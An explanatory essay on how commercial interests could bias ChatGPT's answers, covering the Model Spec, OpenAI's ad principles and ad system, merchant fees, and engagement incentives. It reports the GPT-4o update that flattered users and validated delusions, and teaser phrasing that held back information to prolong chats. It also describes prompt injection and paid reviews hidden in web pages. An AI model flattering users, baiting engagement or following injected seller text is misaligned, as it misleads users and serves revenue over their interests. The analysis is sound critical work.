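OpenAI encourages API developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the first-party principles but doesn't require it. An employer could have its staff's ChatGPT recommend software the company has already paid for, which is often reasonable. OpenAI justifies this partly by saying that people can always get "a transparent experience" from its consumer products. People who don't trust a shop's AI assistant are thus supposed to be able to turn to the consumer version of ChatGPT, so the promises about it have to be stronger.

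### One purchase, five routes

Suppose a freelance programmer asks ChatGPT which coding assistant to buy. OpenAI sells one, Codex, but a competitor's cheaper tool would suit her best. A commercial interest could bias the answer at five points, and different clauses of the Model Spec apply at each.

The tilt could begin in training. If graders preferred practice answers that mentioned Codex, the model might learn to rate Codex highly. It would then recommend Codex in something like good faith, without aiming to earn money for OpenAI, so the ban on revenue as a goal would not cover it. The promise to optimise for users' benefit applies if OpenAI intended the effect. Even if nobody intended it, the answer falls short of the default on objectivity. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches behaviour contrary to the Spec as a serious bug, which it resolves by changing either the behaviour or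 the Spec, though only a change in behaviour would help the programmer here.

Some of OpenAI's training guidance may not be in the published text. OpenAI says the October 2025 edition may not include "every detail" but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends. In the LessWrong discussion of thezvi's post on the February 2025 edition, a commenter relayed an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the missing details were adjustments made during training and would eventually enter the Spec. A reply urged OpenAI to put this in an official statement, which would be harder to go back on. An unpublished rule to favor Codex would contradict what OpenAI has said publicly, but the programmer has no way to check for one.

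A system message would work faster than training. OpenAI could tell the model to list Codex first in any comparison, and she would never see the instruction. OpenAI has closed this route in ChatGPT more firmly than any other, through the pledge on system messages, the principle on customisation and, on the stricter reading, the ban on upselling. These rules might not prevent a subtler version, in which OpenAI fills the system message with accurate, current facts about Codex so that the model answers questions about it correctly, but includes nothing on its competitors. The model would then have much better information about Codex than about the other products, even though nobody had set out to compromise its objectivity.

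The protection is weaker outside ChatGPT. OpenAI can also insert system messages into conversations that run through the API, but the pledge covers only first-party products. If the programmer asked her question in another company's app, "No other objectives" would be the main barrier to a message favoring Codex.

If the company that built that other app sells its own coding assistant, it may also add a developer message telling the model to recommend it, just as Acme may promote its own goods. The bans on agendas and upselling don't protect the user from this, and under the Spec it is up to her to notice whose app she is using. In ChatGPT, OpenAI would be the developer, and the principle on customisation should rule out the same instruction.

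ChatGPT may also search the web before it answers. A command hidden in a seller's page has no authority by default, though OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that relevant tool outputs can sometimes have implicit authority if following them fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The exception makes sense when a user asks the model to follow an installation guide. It shouldn't cover the seller's command, because a user who wants a comparison hasn't asked the model to follow one seller's instructions.

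A page full of glowing reviews that the seller paid for would be more effective than a hidden command, because the reviews give the model bad evidence rather than an instruction it should ignore. The bans on agendas and upselling don't apply, since the model has no agenda. The programmer has to rely on the model's judgement about sources and on the Spec's default of objectivity. If OpenAI's search tool ranked a business partner's pages higher, the model might accurately summarise slanted results. The Spec wouldn't cover that ranking, because it is a product decision and the Spec covers only the model.

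One of the new examples in the October 2026 edition could help her notice a bias, whichever of these ways it arose. According to Infobae, a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. If the model treated her purchase the same way, it would have to tell her that it ranked Codex first because it assumed she wanted a tool from the company whose chatbot she already uses. She could then say she cares more about the price.

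The fifth route is an advertisement beside the answer. A seller of coding tools could pay for the space while the model recommends something else, and nothing in the Spec governs whether the advertisement appears, what it promotes or how closely it matches the user's question. The Spec would apply only if the advertiser's money also affected the model's answer, which would have to happen through training, a message or the material the model retrieves. OpenAI addresses that possibility in a separate advertising principle, answer independence, under which advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

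## What has OpenAI promised about advertising in ChatGPT?

In January 2026, a little over three weeks before the first ads appeared in ChatGPT, OpenAI published five principles on advertising, including its promise of answer independence. It has since changed where ads can appear, how it ranks them and what advertisers can buy, but still cites the same five principles.

### From a last resort to a worldwide business

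Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that advertising would be a "last resort" as a business model. In January 2026, according to Storyboard18, he confirmed the plan to show ads in ChatGPT, citing the cost of running AI systems and the need to serve people who prefer not to pay.

His view had softened in between. SemiAnalysis' *GPT 5 Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* quotes a later interview in which he thought it possible to be "a good ad driven company", though he saw problems with it. PPC Land (2026) reports that he was still criticising Google in November 2025, calling its search ads "dependent on Google doing badly". He presumably meant that if a search engine always put the best result first, sellers would have less reason to pay for a place above it.

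On 2 December 2025, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans so staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, news reports that month suggested that OpenAI's models might give sponsored content priority in their answers. On 16 January 2026, OpenAI published its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Altman added on X that OpenAI would "not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you".

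The American test began on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). At first only some eligible users saw ads, a spokesperson said in AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. On 26 March OpenAI reported encouraging early results and announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 7 May it added plans for the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, where ads were running by 11 August. A week later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced the move into 31 European countries. By 22 October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

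OpenAI initially charged advertisers for views, and prices soon fell. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* describes a leaked sales document from late March that offered a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price. On 5 May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and a tool that lets businesses buy ads without a salesperson (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

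OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August, advertisers in most campaigns either paid per click or aimed for an outcome such as a purchase. The company put its advertising revenue at $1 billion a year, based on its rate at the time. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* reports that its goal for 2030 is $100 billion.

In November, the advertising technology companies Magnite and PubMatic began offering the ChatGPT ad space that OpenAI could not fill through its own sales. Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026) says that OpenAI still controls where and when each ad appears.

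### Who sees ads, and where

Ads may appear on ChatGPT's Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* exempts the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. People on the Free plan can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. Go subscribers can't switch ads off. To avoid them, they have to return to the Free plan and switch them off there, or upgrade to Plus.

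When someone on the free version without ads reaches a usage limit, ChatGPT may display a banner offering a paid plan or a return to ads. The Spec's ban on upselling doesn't cover that banner, which comes from the product, not the model.

OpenAI does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, based on their stated age or a prediction from how they use ChatGPT. In February it also showed no ads to people who were not logged in, or in its Atlas browser, in Temporary Chats, or right after ChatGPT generated an image, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*. Temporary Chats are still free of ads. But by October OpenAI was describing ads for logged-out visitors, whose age it cannot estimate from an account. It says those ads are suitable for all audiences. A child could therefore see ads when logged out that they would not see when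 logged in.

ChatGPT now shows ads while it generates images, a moment OpenAI had previously excluded from advertising. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced the format on 5 October, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reproduced it in November. The ad appears under the headline "Here's an ad while we create your image" and disappears when the image is ready. One user complained that he got a pet food ad in a conversation that had nothing to do with dogs.

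OpenAI's rules on ads near sensitive subjects have become more detailed and, in one respect, narrower. In January OpenAI said ads would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its help page now refers to "personal health" rather than health in general. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition affecting the user, a relative or a close friend. It also bars them when someone discloses grief, loneliness, urgent legal jeopardy or serious financial hardship, or shows an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

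OpenAI treats general questions about the same subjects differently. Ritendra Datta, an engineering lead on OpenAI's ad system, said in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that its software distinguishes people discussing their own mental health from people learning about mental illness. Ads may be acceptable for the second group. A student asking about the history of antidepressants could see an ad under this approach, although the January wording seemed to rule that out. OpenAI relies on automated classifiers for these decisions because ChatGPT handles millions of requests a minute.

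Separate rules cover who may advertise. OpenAI mainly accepts ads for household goods, local services, travel, entertainment, education and digital products, and it refuses political, gambling, alcohol and dating ads. Some approved American advertisers may also promote credit cards, personal loans, mortgages, health insurance and hospitals. A mortgage ad could appear when someone asks how mortgages work, but it should not appear when someone says they are about to lose their home.

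### What the five principles rule out

OpenAI has restated its principles more briefly since January. The table compares the original version with the October 2026 copy of the user help page. AGI (artificial general intelligence) broadly means AI that can match or outdo people at intellectual tasks.

| Principle | January 2026 | Help page, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mission alignment | OpenAI's mission is "to ensure AGI benefits all of humanity"; its advertising is "always in support of that mission and making AI more accessible" | Advertising "supports our mission" because it widens access to AI |
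| Answer independence | "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you"; instead, they are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you"; OpenAI always labels ads clearly and keeps them separate | "Ads do not influence answers"; they are "clearly labeled" and separate |
| Conversation privacy | "We keep your conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers"; "we never sell your data to advertisers" | "We keep conversations private from advertisers"; "we never sell user data" |
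| Choice and control | "You control how your data is used"; users can turn off personalisation and clear ad data "at any time"; there will always be "a way to not see ads", including an ad-free paid tier | "You control ad personalization"; users can clear ad data "at any time"; there will always be "a way to avoid ads", including ad-free paid tiers and a free option with tighter limits |
| Long-term value | "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT"; OpenAI puts "user trust and user experience over revenue" | "We don't optimize for time spent"; the priority of trust and experience over revenue is unchanged |

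The help page links to the January post for the full principles, so the new wording is probably a summary and not a revision. But it omits the statement about what answers are "optimized" for, which would matter if OpenAI ever treated the short version as complete. The promise that ads don't influence answers could refer only to what happens during a conversation, while the omitted statement also covers how OpenAI builds the model. That statement is the part of the advertising principles closest to the company's separate commitment to train for users' benefit and not for revenue.

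In practice, the principle of mission alignment gives OpenAI a reason to have ads but rules out very little, because the company can describe almost any advertising income as paying for wider access to AI. Benji Shomair, its vice-president of monetisation, went further in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, saying that the mission "actually requires" an advertising business.

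Under the answer independence principle, a seller may not pay to have ChatGPT mention its product, rank it higher or leave out a rival's advantages, and OpenAI may not disguise an ad as part of an answer. The principle does allow an answer to influence which ads appear. If ChatGPT recommends one brand of running shoe, a competitor could advertise its own shoes directly underneath.

Altman's version on X is broader in one way, because he ruled out taking money to influence an answer even when no ad is involved. If a hotel chain secretly paid for better reviews, that would break his pledge. It would also conflict with the January statement about what answers are optimised for, but less obviously with the sentence about ads.

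Under its conversation privacy promise, OpenAI may not give or sell chats to advertisers. It may still use its own software to read those chats and choose ads, and it may accept personal data from advertisers. According to AdExchanger, businesses have been able since August to upload customers' email addresses or phone numbers to target ads to those people.

That is compatible with the principle, but harder to reconcile with OpenAI's February assurance that it would build guardrails against narrow targeting. In October, Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's monetisation partnerships, was still playing down the importance of identity. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* quotes her as saying that "knowing who the person is, I think matters less" than what the person is trying to do.

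OpenAI's promise of choice and control means it could not make ads compulsory for everyone. But it has not promised to keep the ad-free plans at any particular price, or to keep the free alternative useful. Users who turn off personalisation still see ads matched to their current conversation, although OpenAI stops using their past chats and ad history to choose them.

Whether ads are personalised by default may depend on where someone lives. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reported in August that OpenAI would ask people to opt in before personalised ads began, whereas Digiday wrote that users had to switch personalisation off. OpenAI says personalised ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

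Under "Long-term value", OpenAI makes a stricter promise about time than the one it attributes to the Spec, because the promise isn't limited to "non-beneficial" time. Its promise to put trust before revenue is harder to apply because OpenAI doesn't say how much revenue it would give up, or for how much trust.

### How an ad reaches the screen

Suppose the freelance programmer from the earlier example uses the Free plan and asks ChatGPT which coding assistant to buy. The chat model writes her answer, and a separate system decides whether to show an ad. EconoTimes reports that a slowdown or failure in the ad system doesn't delay the answer.

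The ad system has its own language model, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how it interprets what the user wants over several turns of a conversation and turns that into search queries. In an example from OpenAI's engineers, reported in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator might then search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", though the user never connected the two.

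The system uses the queries to retrieve possible ads, then filters and scores them. The best ads enter an auction, which sets the price and picks the winner. The system may also return no ad, which the engineers call an ordinary and successful outcome.

In the programmer's case, the system can use her current conversation, general location and language. If personalisation is on, it can also use her past chats, memories and the ads she has clicked or hidden. It also uses the text of each ad and the page the ad links to.

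Advertisers can supply "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant. For example, a seller of coding tools could describe freelancers comparing software. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* guide for advertisers warns that hints don't guarantee a place in any specific conversation. Advertisers also set a maximum bid, and OpenAI recommends starting at $3 to $5 a click.

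In February, OpenAI said it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat", but it now says it considers "relevance and advertiser bids" when ranking competing ads. According to AdExchanger, the orchestrator checks whether an ad would be of value to the user before considering its value to the advertiser. An advertiser's bid can therefore determine which of two useful ads the user sees. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise of answer independence, which covers ChatGPT's answers and not the order of the ads.

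The winning ad appears below the answer, labeled as sponsored. The chat model can't see the ad by default, so it may lack the context to answer if the programmer asks "Is that any good?" She can open the ad's menu and choose "Ask ChatGPT" to share the ad with the model and ask questions about it. OpenAI says advertisers have no influence over those answers either.

OpenAI doesn't add ad clicks or ads the user has hidden to ChatGPT's memory. But if a user shares an ad with ChatGPT and discusses it, ChatGPT can refer back to that conversation in later chats if the user has enabled that setting. The model could then draw on an advertiser's claims weeks later, though only because the user shared the ad.

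The advertiser receives totals for views, clicks, spending and conversions (purchases or other actions it wants to count). It doesn't see the programmer's question or the orchestrator's query. According to Search Engine Journal, Vijaye Raji, who heads technology for OpenAI's applications, told Adweek that advertisers should not expect reports on either.

An advertiser can still work out a little about individuals. It can add a tracking code to its link, so that when the programmer clicks, its website can record that she came from a particular ChatGPT campaign. If the campaign's hints described freelancers choosing software, the advertiser can guess what she was discussing. This is an inference from how the links work, and OpenAI has not described it as a way to identify users' topics.

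Users can check an ad's label, its position and the "About this ad" panel, which explains why they saw it. But they have to take OpenAI's word that the chat model and the ad system are separate, and that the orchestrator puts users before advertisers.

Separating ads from the model when it answers also doesn't settle whether advertising data is used to train it. OpenAI now collects data on which ads lead to clicks and sales, and it presumably knows which conversations those ads appeared in. If it trained the chat model on that data, the model could learn to steer conversations towards purchases even if no ads appeared in its input. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for the ad business, came closest to ruling this out when he told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Nothing OpenAI has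 published suggests that it trains ChatGPT on advertising results, and doing so to raise revenue would contradict the January principle.

### When the advertiser supplies the answers

In September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, a format that makes "the answers ChatGPT gives you" harder to define. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced the agents, which people can chat with after clicking an ad. The advertiser chooses the material the agent relies on, such as a product list or a help centre, according to AdExchanger.

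If the programmer clicks an ad for a coding tool and asks the ad's agent whether a rival is cheaper, her answer will come from a chatbot that works from the seller's documents. OpenAI can say that answer independence still holds, because the sponsored agent is part of the ad and ChatGPT's answer came earlier. That distinction is reasonable as long as she notices she has moved from ChatGPT to the sponsored agent.

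She may find that harder than recognising a banner, because both conversations are in text and start from ChatGPT. OpenAI's ad policies already prohibit ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance, functionality or voice in a way that could make users think the ad is part of the product. The company will have to apply that rule to ads whose main attraction is that they work like a chatbot.

If OpenAI treats an agent's sponsor as a developer, the agent may promote the sponsor's products, as Acme's shopping assistant may promote Acme's. But the programmer went to ChatGPT for general advice, not to a seller's assistant.

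The conversation privacy principle also works differently when someone messages an advertiser through an ad. OpenAI says the advertiser sees the messages the person sends it directly, but not the rest of their chats. For example, if someone explains a money problem to a bank's agent, the bank sees that explanation.

### Shopping results and merchant fees

OpenAI can also earn money without ads, from sales of products that appear in ChatGPT's answers. When it introduced purchases within ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that product results were unsponsored and ranked by relevance, and that merchants would pay a small fee on completed sales, which would not influence the results. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same item, it would rank them by factors including price, availability, quality and whether they offered checkout in ChatGPT.

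That factor has an innocent reason, since buying without leaving the chat is convenient. But the factor also means that a merchant who paid the fee could be listed above one who didn't, for a reason connected to the arrangement that earned OpenAI the fee. A user couldn't tell from the list how much weight the factor had.

Altman had described a way to limit this conflict in the interview that SemiAnalysis quotes. He said OpenAI might take some revenue when people click on something "we'd show anyway", with "a flat thing for everything". If every merchant pays on the same terms, OpenAI has no reason to favor one merchant over another for a higher commission.

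Equal terms wouldn't remove every incentive. With a fee of 2 percent, for example, OpenAI would earn $1 from a $50 pair of headphones and $4 from a $200 pair, so it would earn more if ChatGPT recommended the expensive pair. With a fixed fee per sale, it would earn the same from both, but nothing if ChatGPT told the user to keep their old headphones. Only a rule about how the model recommends products deals with those cases.

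The January 2026 principles mention neither merchant fees nor product rankings, so they do not restate or replace the 2025 terms. Their sentence about ads doesn't clearly cover merchant fees, because a commission on a sale is not an ad. Their sentence about optimising answers for what is most helpful does cover product rankings if a product list counts as part of an answer, as most users would probably assume. Altman's promise not to accept money to influence answers is the most directly relevant, but he made it in a social media post.

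### Where the promise is written

OpenAI makes its advertising promises in company posts, help pages and interviews. It has not announced an advertising clause in any edition of the Model Spec since January, including the reorganised edition of October 2026. OpenAI no longer announces every change to the Spec, so the lack of an announcement is good evidence, but not proof, that the Spec still doesn't include the promise that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers.

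A promise in a company post has no authority in the Model Spec's chain of command. The Spec does bar the model from treating revenue as a goal and makes objectivity a default. These two rules cover much of what OpenAI promised, but OpenAI wrote both before ChatGPT carried ads.

This makes little difference in an ordinary conversation, because a model that can't see an ad doesn't need an instruction to ignore it. Hiding the ad is also a stronger safeguard than such an instruction, since models don't always follow instructions. A written rule would matter more after someone chooses "Ask ChatGPT", when the model can see the ad. The Spec's general rule that quoted material has no authority should then apply. If an ad contained the words "tell the user this is the best choice", the model should treat them as information to assess rather than an instruction to follow.

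Where OpenAI makes the promise also affects how easily outsiders can track changes to it. OpenAI publishes each version of the Spec, so anyone can compare them. Its help page shows when it was last updated but not what changed. Bids now affect how ads are ranked, and readers can notice this change only because the February post is still online.

ChatGPT's own answers about its ads are less reliable than these documents. In February, an AdExchanger journalist asked ChatGPT why no ads had appeared, and OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong. A model that lacks accurate information about the ad system could just as easily be wrong when it says that no advertiser has influenced its advice.

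### What OpenAI reports from the test

On 26 March, a little over six weeks into the American test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of people dismissing ads, and improving relevance. It gave these results as reasons to expand abroad. On 31 August it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong" during the international rollout.

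The company published no figures with either statement. It didn't say what the trust metrics were, how many people they covered, or how large a fall it could have detected. The August wording is also weaker, because a measure can remain strong even if it has slipped. "No impact" implies a comparison with what would have happened without ads.

The low dismissal rate is hard to interpret because people who find ads useful don't dismiss them, but neither do people who have learned to scroll past them. Six weeks is also a short time to judge trust, particularly since only some eligible users saw ads at the start and the company has since added new formats and more precise targeting.

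More importantly, these results are about how people responded to ads, so they don't show whether OpenAI kept its promise of answer independence, which is about what ChatGPT told them. If ads had slightly biased its recommendations, most users would have had no way to notice, and their trust might not have changed. OpenAI could have tested the promise more directly during the early rollout by asking ChatGPT the same product questions in accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations. That test would detect any effect of showing ads to particular users, but not a bias trained into the model for everyone.

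## Does the wish to keep people using ChatGPT shape its answers?

ChatGPT's answers can have a commercial slant even when no advertiser is involved, because OpenAI also gains when people come back to the app. Training can produce a model that brings them back even if no one tells it to sell anything.

### Why usage is worth money without ads

Engagement, meaning how often and how long people use a product, matters to any company that sells subscriptions, because a customer who hasn't opened an app for a month is likely to cancel. Free users who come back often are also more likely to reach usage limits and consider paying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed OpenAI's target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that the rate of subscriber cancellations remained a challenge.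 A company with such a target will notice when a new model brings people back.

Without ads, OpenAI gains more from people returning regularly than from long conversations, because every answer uses computing power and a subscriber who chats for four hours a day pays the same monthly fee as one who asks two questions. Advertising on the Free and Go plans strengthens the incentive to prolong conversations, since a longer conversation offers more chances to show an ad.

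### How approval can beat accuracy

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training a chat model with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

Suppose a woman shows ChatGPT her plan to quit her job and open a café, and her budget leaves out the rent. ChatGPT could give a blunt answer that points out the missing rent, or a flattering one that praises her courage and mentions costs only in general terms. The scores below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

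| | Blunt answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Expected user rating | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Reward if ratings count for 20% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Reward if ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.775 |

Training favors the blunt answer as long as ratings count for less than 40 percent of the reward. Above that, it favors the flattering one, even though nobody has asked for flattery. If two answers are equally accurate, even a tiny weight on ratings makes training favor the higher-rated one.

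User approval can also affect which model OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company gives a candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test against the existing version. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". A candidate that flatters people could do well on all of these, even if its training had rewarded only accuracy.

The model doesn't have a goal of raising revenue in either case, so the Spec's ban on such goals doesn't clearly apply. The promise about "non-beneficial time-on-site" covers only what OpenAI intends.

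### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and then updated its personality and general helpfulness several times. It began releasing another update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

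OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the second, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the café example, this would be like raising the weight on ratings from 20 to 50 percent.

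OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its staff gave other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". It also quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. These explanations are compatible, but OpenAI published no experiment that separated the causes, for example by retraining the model without the new signal.

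Before launch, OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions had raised no concerns, and people in the A/B test liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", yet none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured it. The company launched the model despite the testers' unease because users liked it, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

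The Spec had discouraged sycophancy since its 12 February 2025 edition, ten weeks before the update. The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI wanted future models to give more honest feedback. OpenAI described the testers who raised doubts as experienced model designers who had "internalized the Model Spec". The Spec may therefore have helped them notice the problem, but it did not give them the power to stop the launch.

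OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage praise that users soon regret, but it would work less well for users who stay happy with a chatbot that never disagrees. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

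### What reporters found about usage metrics

In November 2025 the New York Times published an investigation of the episode. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Several outlets reprinted or summarised the article, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

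The Khaleej Times reprint, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, says that the winning candidate in the A/B test was called HH internally. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

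OpenAI's account fits most of this. The company said that testers had doubts, that it overruled them because of the A/B results, and that such tests include usage patterns. It didn't say that return visits had counted in HH's favor. Whether they did matters because approval can be a genuine, if unreliable, sign that an answer helped someone, whereas return visits are also closely tied to subscription income.

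The two accounts differ more on when the trouble began. OpenAI's explanations focus on one faulty update. But The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint, says that Sam Altman and other leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the earlier version was already drawing people in this way, returning to it undid only the most recent part of the problem.

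*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a separate press report from December 2025, supports the idea of a longer history. It describes a method OpenAI called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily this way didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model, so engineers kept relying on users' choices for later updates, despite warnings from some staff.

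Low (2025), a blog that reposted what appears to be the same report, quotes a person who worked on the model describing the effect on daily users as "a 'wow' bump". The reporter, relying partly on unnamed sources, writes that Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst aspects of the approach and could now benefit from it. If this account is accurate, OpenAI did not conclude from the episode that it should stop training on what users prefer.

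That isn't necessarily a bad decision. People's choices help show which answers are clear, relevant and useful, and a company that ignored them could easily build a worse product. But OpenAI's public promises about engagement, in its March 2026 essay on the Spec and its advertising principles, refer to time and don't mention return visits. OpenAI could keep both promises while choosing models partly by how often people come back.

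How often people return to ChatGPT is better evidence that it helps them than how long they stay, because people tend to abandon a tool that wastes their time, but it is still imperfect evidence. In research on emotional use of ChatGPT, OpenAI found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, and that people who saw the AI as a friend were more likely to experience negative effects. The company noted that these were correlations. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, but even then, some of the people who return often would be doing badly.

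### The rules on flattery and attachment

Under "Don't be sycophantic", the Spec says that the model exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI tells the model to keep the facts in its answer the same however the user phrases a question. When someone asks for criticism of their work, the model should give constructive feedback. In one example, a user shares a "haiku" about eating fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer praises the poem's odd details but mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern, while the answer marked as a violation contains only praise.

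The sycophancy clause has had user-level authority since February 2025, according to thezvi's list of that edition's rules. A user can therefore ask for an hour of uncritical encouragement, and a developer can build an app that always provides it. OpenAI's promise about customisation should stop the company from switching the clause off in ChatGPT itself. In August 2026, OpenAI also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, a related problem because agreeing with a user's mistake is a common form of sycophancy.

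"Respect real-world ties", a section with root authority that OpenAI added in October 2025, prohibits the model from engaging in any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human relationships. If a user says they feel like giving up on their friends, the model should acknowledge the frustration and suggest talking to those friends or to someone else. Telling the user to focus on "what you already have here with me" would be a violation. When a user says they are lonely, the model should be warm but shouldn't claim that talking to them makes it happy.

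The rule against encouraging emotional dependence could cost OpenAI money. A person with fewer friends to talk to has more reason to open ChatGPT, and the makers of a companion app might want to encourage that. Neither they nor OpenAI can override the rule by sending the model a message. But the rule doesn't cover engagement in general. If someone spends all evening asking about football statistics because each answer hints at a better one to come, the rule doesn't apply, because no relationship is involved.

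The closest rule for that case is "Have conversational sense", a user-level section about the flow of a conversation. It says that the model's questions should help it tailor its answers, not "merely to keep the conversation going". It also tells the model not to end the conversation before the user does. The model may ask whether there is anything else it can help with after a user says "thank you", but asking this after "talk to you later" is a violation.

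It makes sense to let the user end the conversation, because it would be rude for an assistant to dismiss someone who still has questions. But this default favors a slightly longer conversation when the user's wishes are unclear. Another section calls for answers that are "engaging and enjoyable". A trainer who follows these instructions has to judge when an inviting answer becomes one that mainly encourages the user to send another message.

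### Teasers in 2026

OpenAI had to correct that balance when it reduced the teasers in GPT-5.3 Instant. Its release note of 16 March 2026 lists such phrases as "You'll never believe…", "If you want…" and "I can tell you these three things that…".

An offer that begins "If you want…" is often harmless. If a gardener asks why her tomato leaves are yellow, the model can explain the likely causes and offer to draw up a watering schedule. The Spec encourages such offers in interactive chats. But if the model lists two causes and then promises to reveal the mistake that most gardeners make, it holds back information she needed in the first answer. This gets OpenAI another message but leaves her with a less useful answer. If the model did so deliberately, it could also break the Spec's default against withholding information that would materially change what a user believes.

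OpenAI had announced another update to the same model on 3 March. It reduced "unnecessary dead ends" and aimed to improve conversational flow, and OpenAI said it "directly reflects user feedback". The company hasn't connected the two announcements, but a model trained to avoid dead ends could plausibly learn to finish every answer with a promise of more. The teasers would then be a side effect of something users had asked for. It is also possible that the teasers predated this update and OpenAI took until March to deal with them.

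Either way, people were using a model with this habit ten months after OpenAI promised to check behaviour more strictly before launch. The habit was much less serious than encouraging someone's delusions, and the company may reasonably have decided it didn't justify blocking a release. OpenAI didn't say how common the phrasing was or how much the update reduced it.

The tests that Guo and Wolfe introduced nine days later cover as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples for each rule. OpenAI says the results show broad improvement over time, although they slightly understate older models' performance because the tests apply newer rules to them. It also runs separate evaluations of sycophancy. Individual examples are a poor way to detect teasers, however, because an offer of further help that is fine once becomes a nuisance after every answer. A better test would measure, across thousands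 of ordinary conversations, what share of answers end by inviting a reply and how many of those hold back something the user had already asked for.

### Training errors or business incentives?

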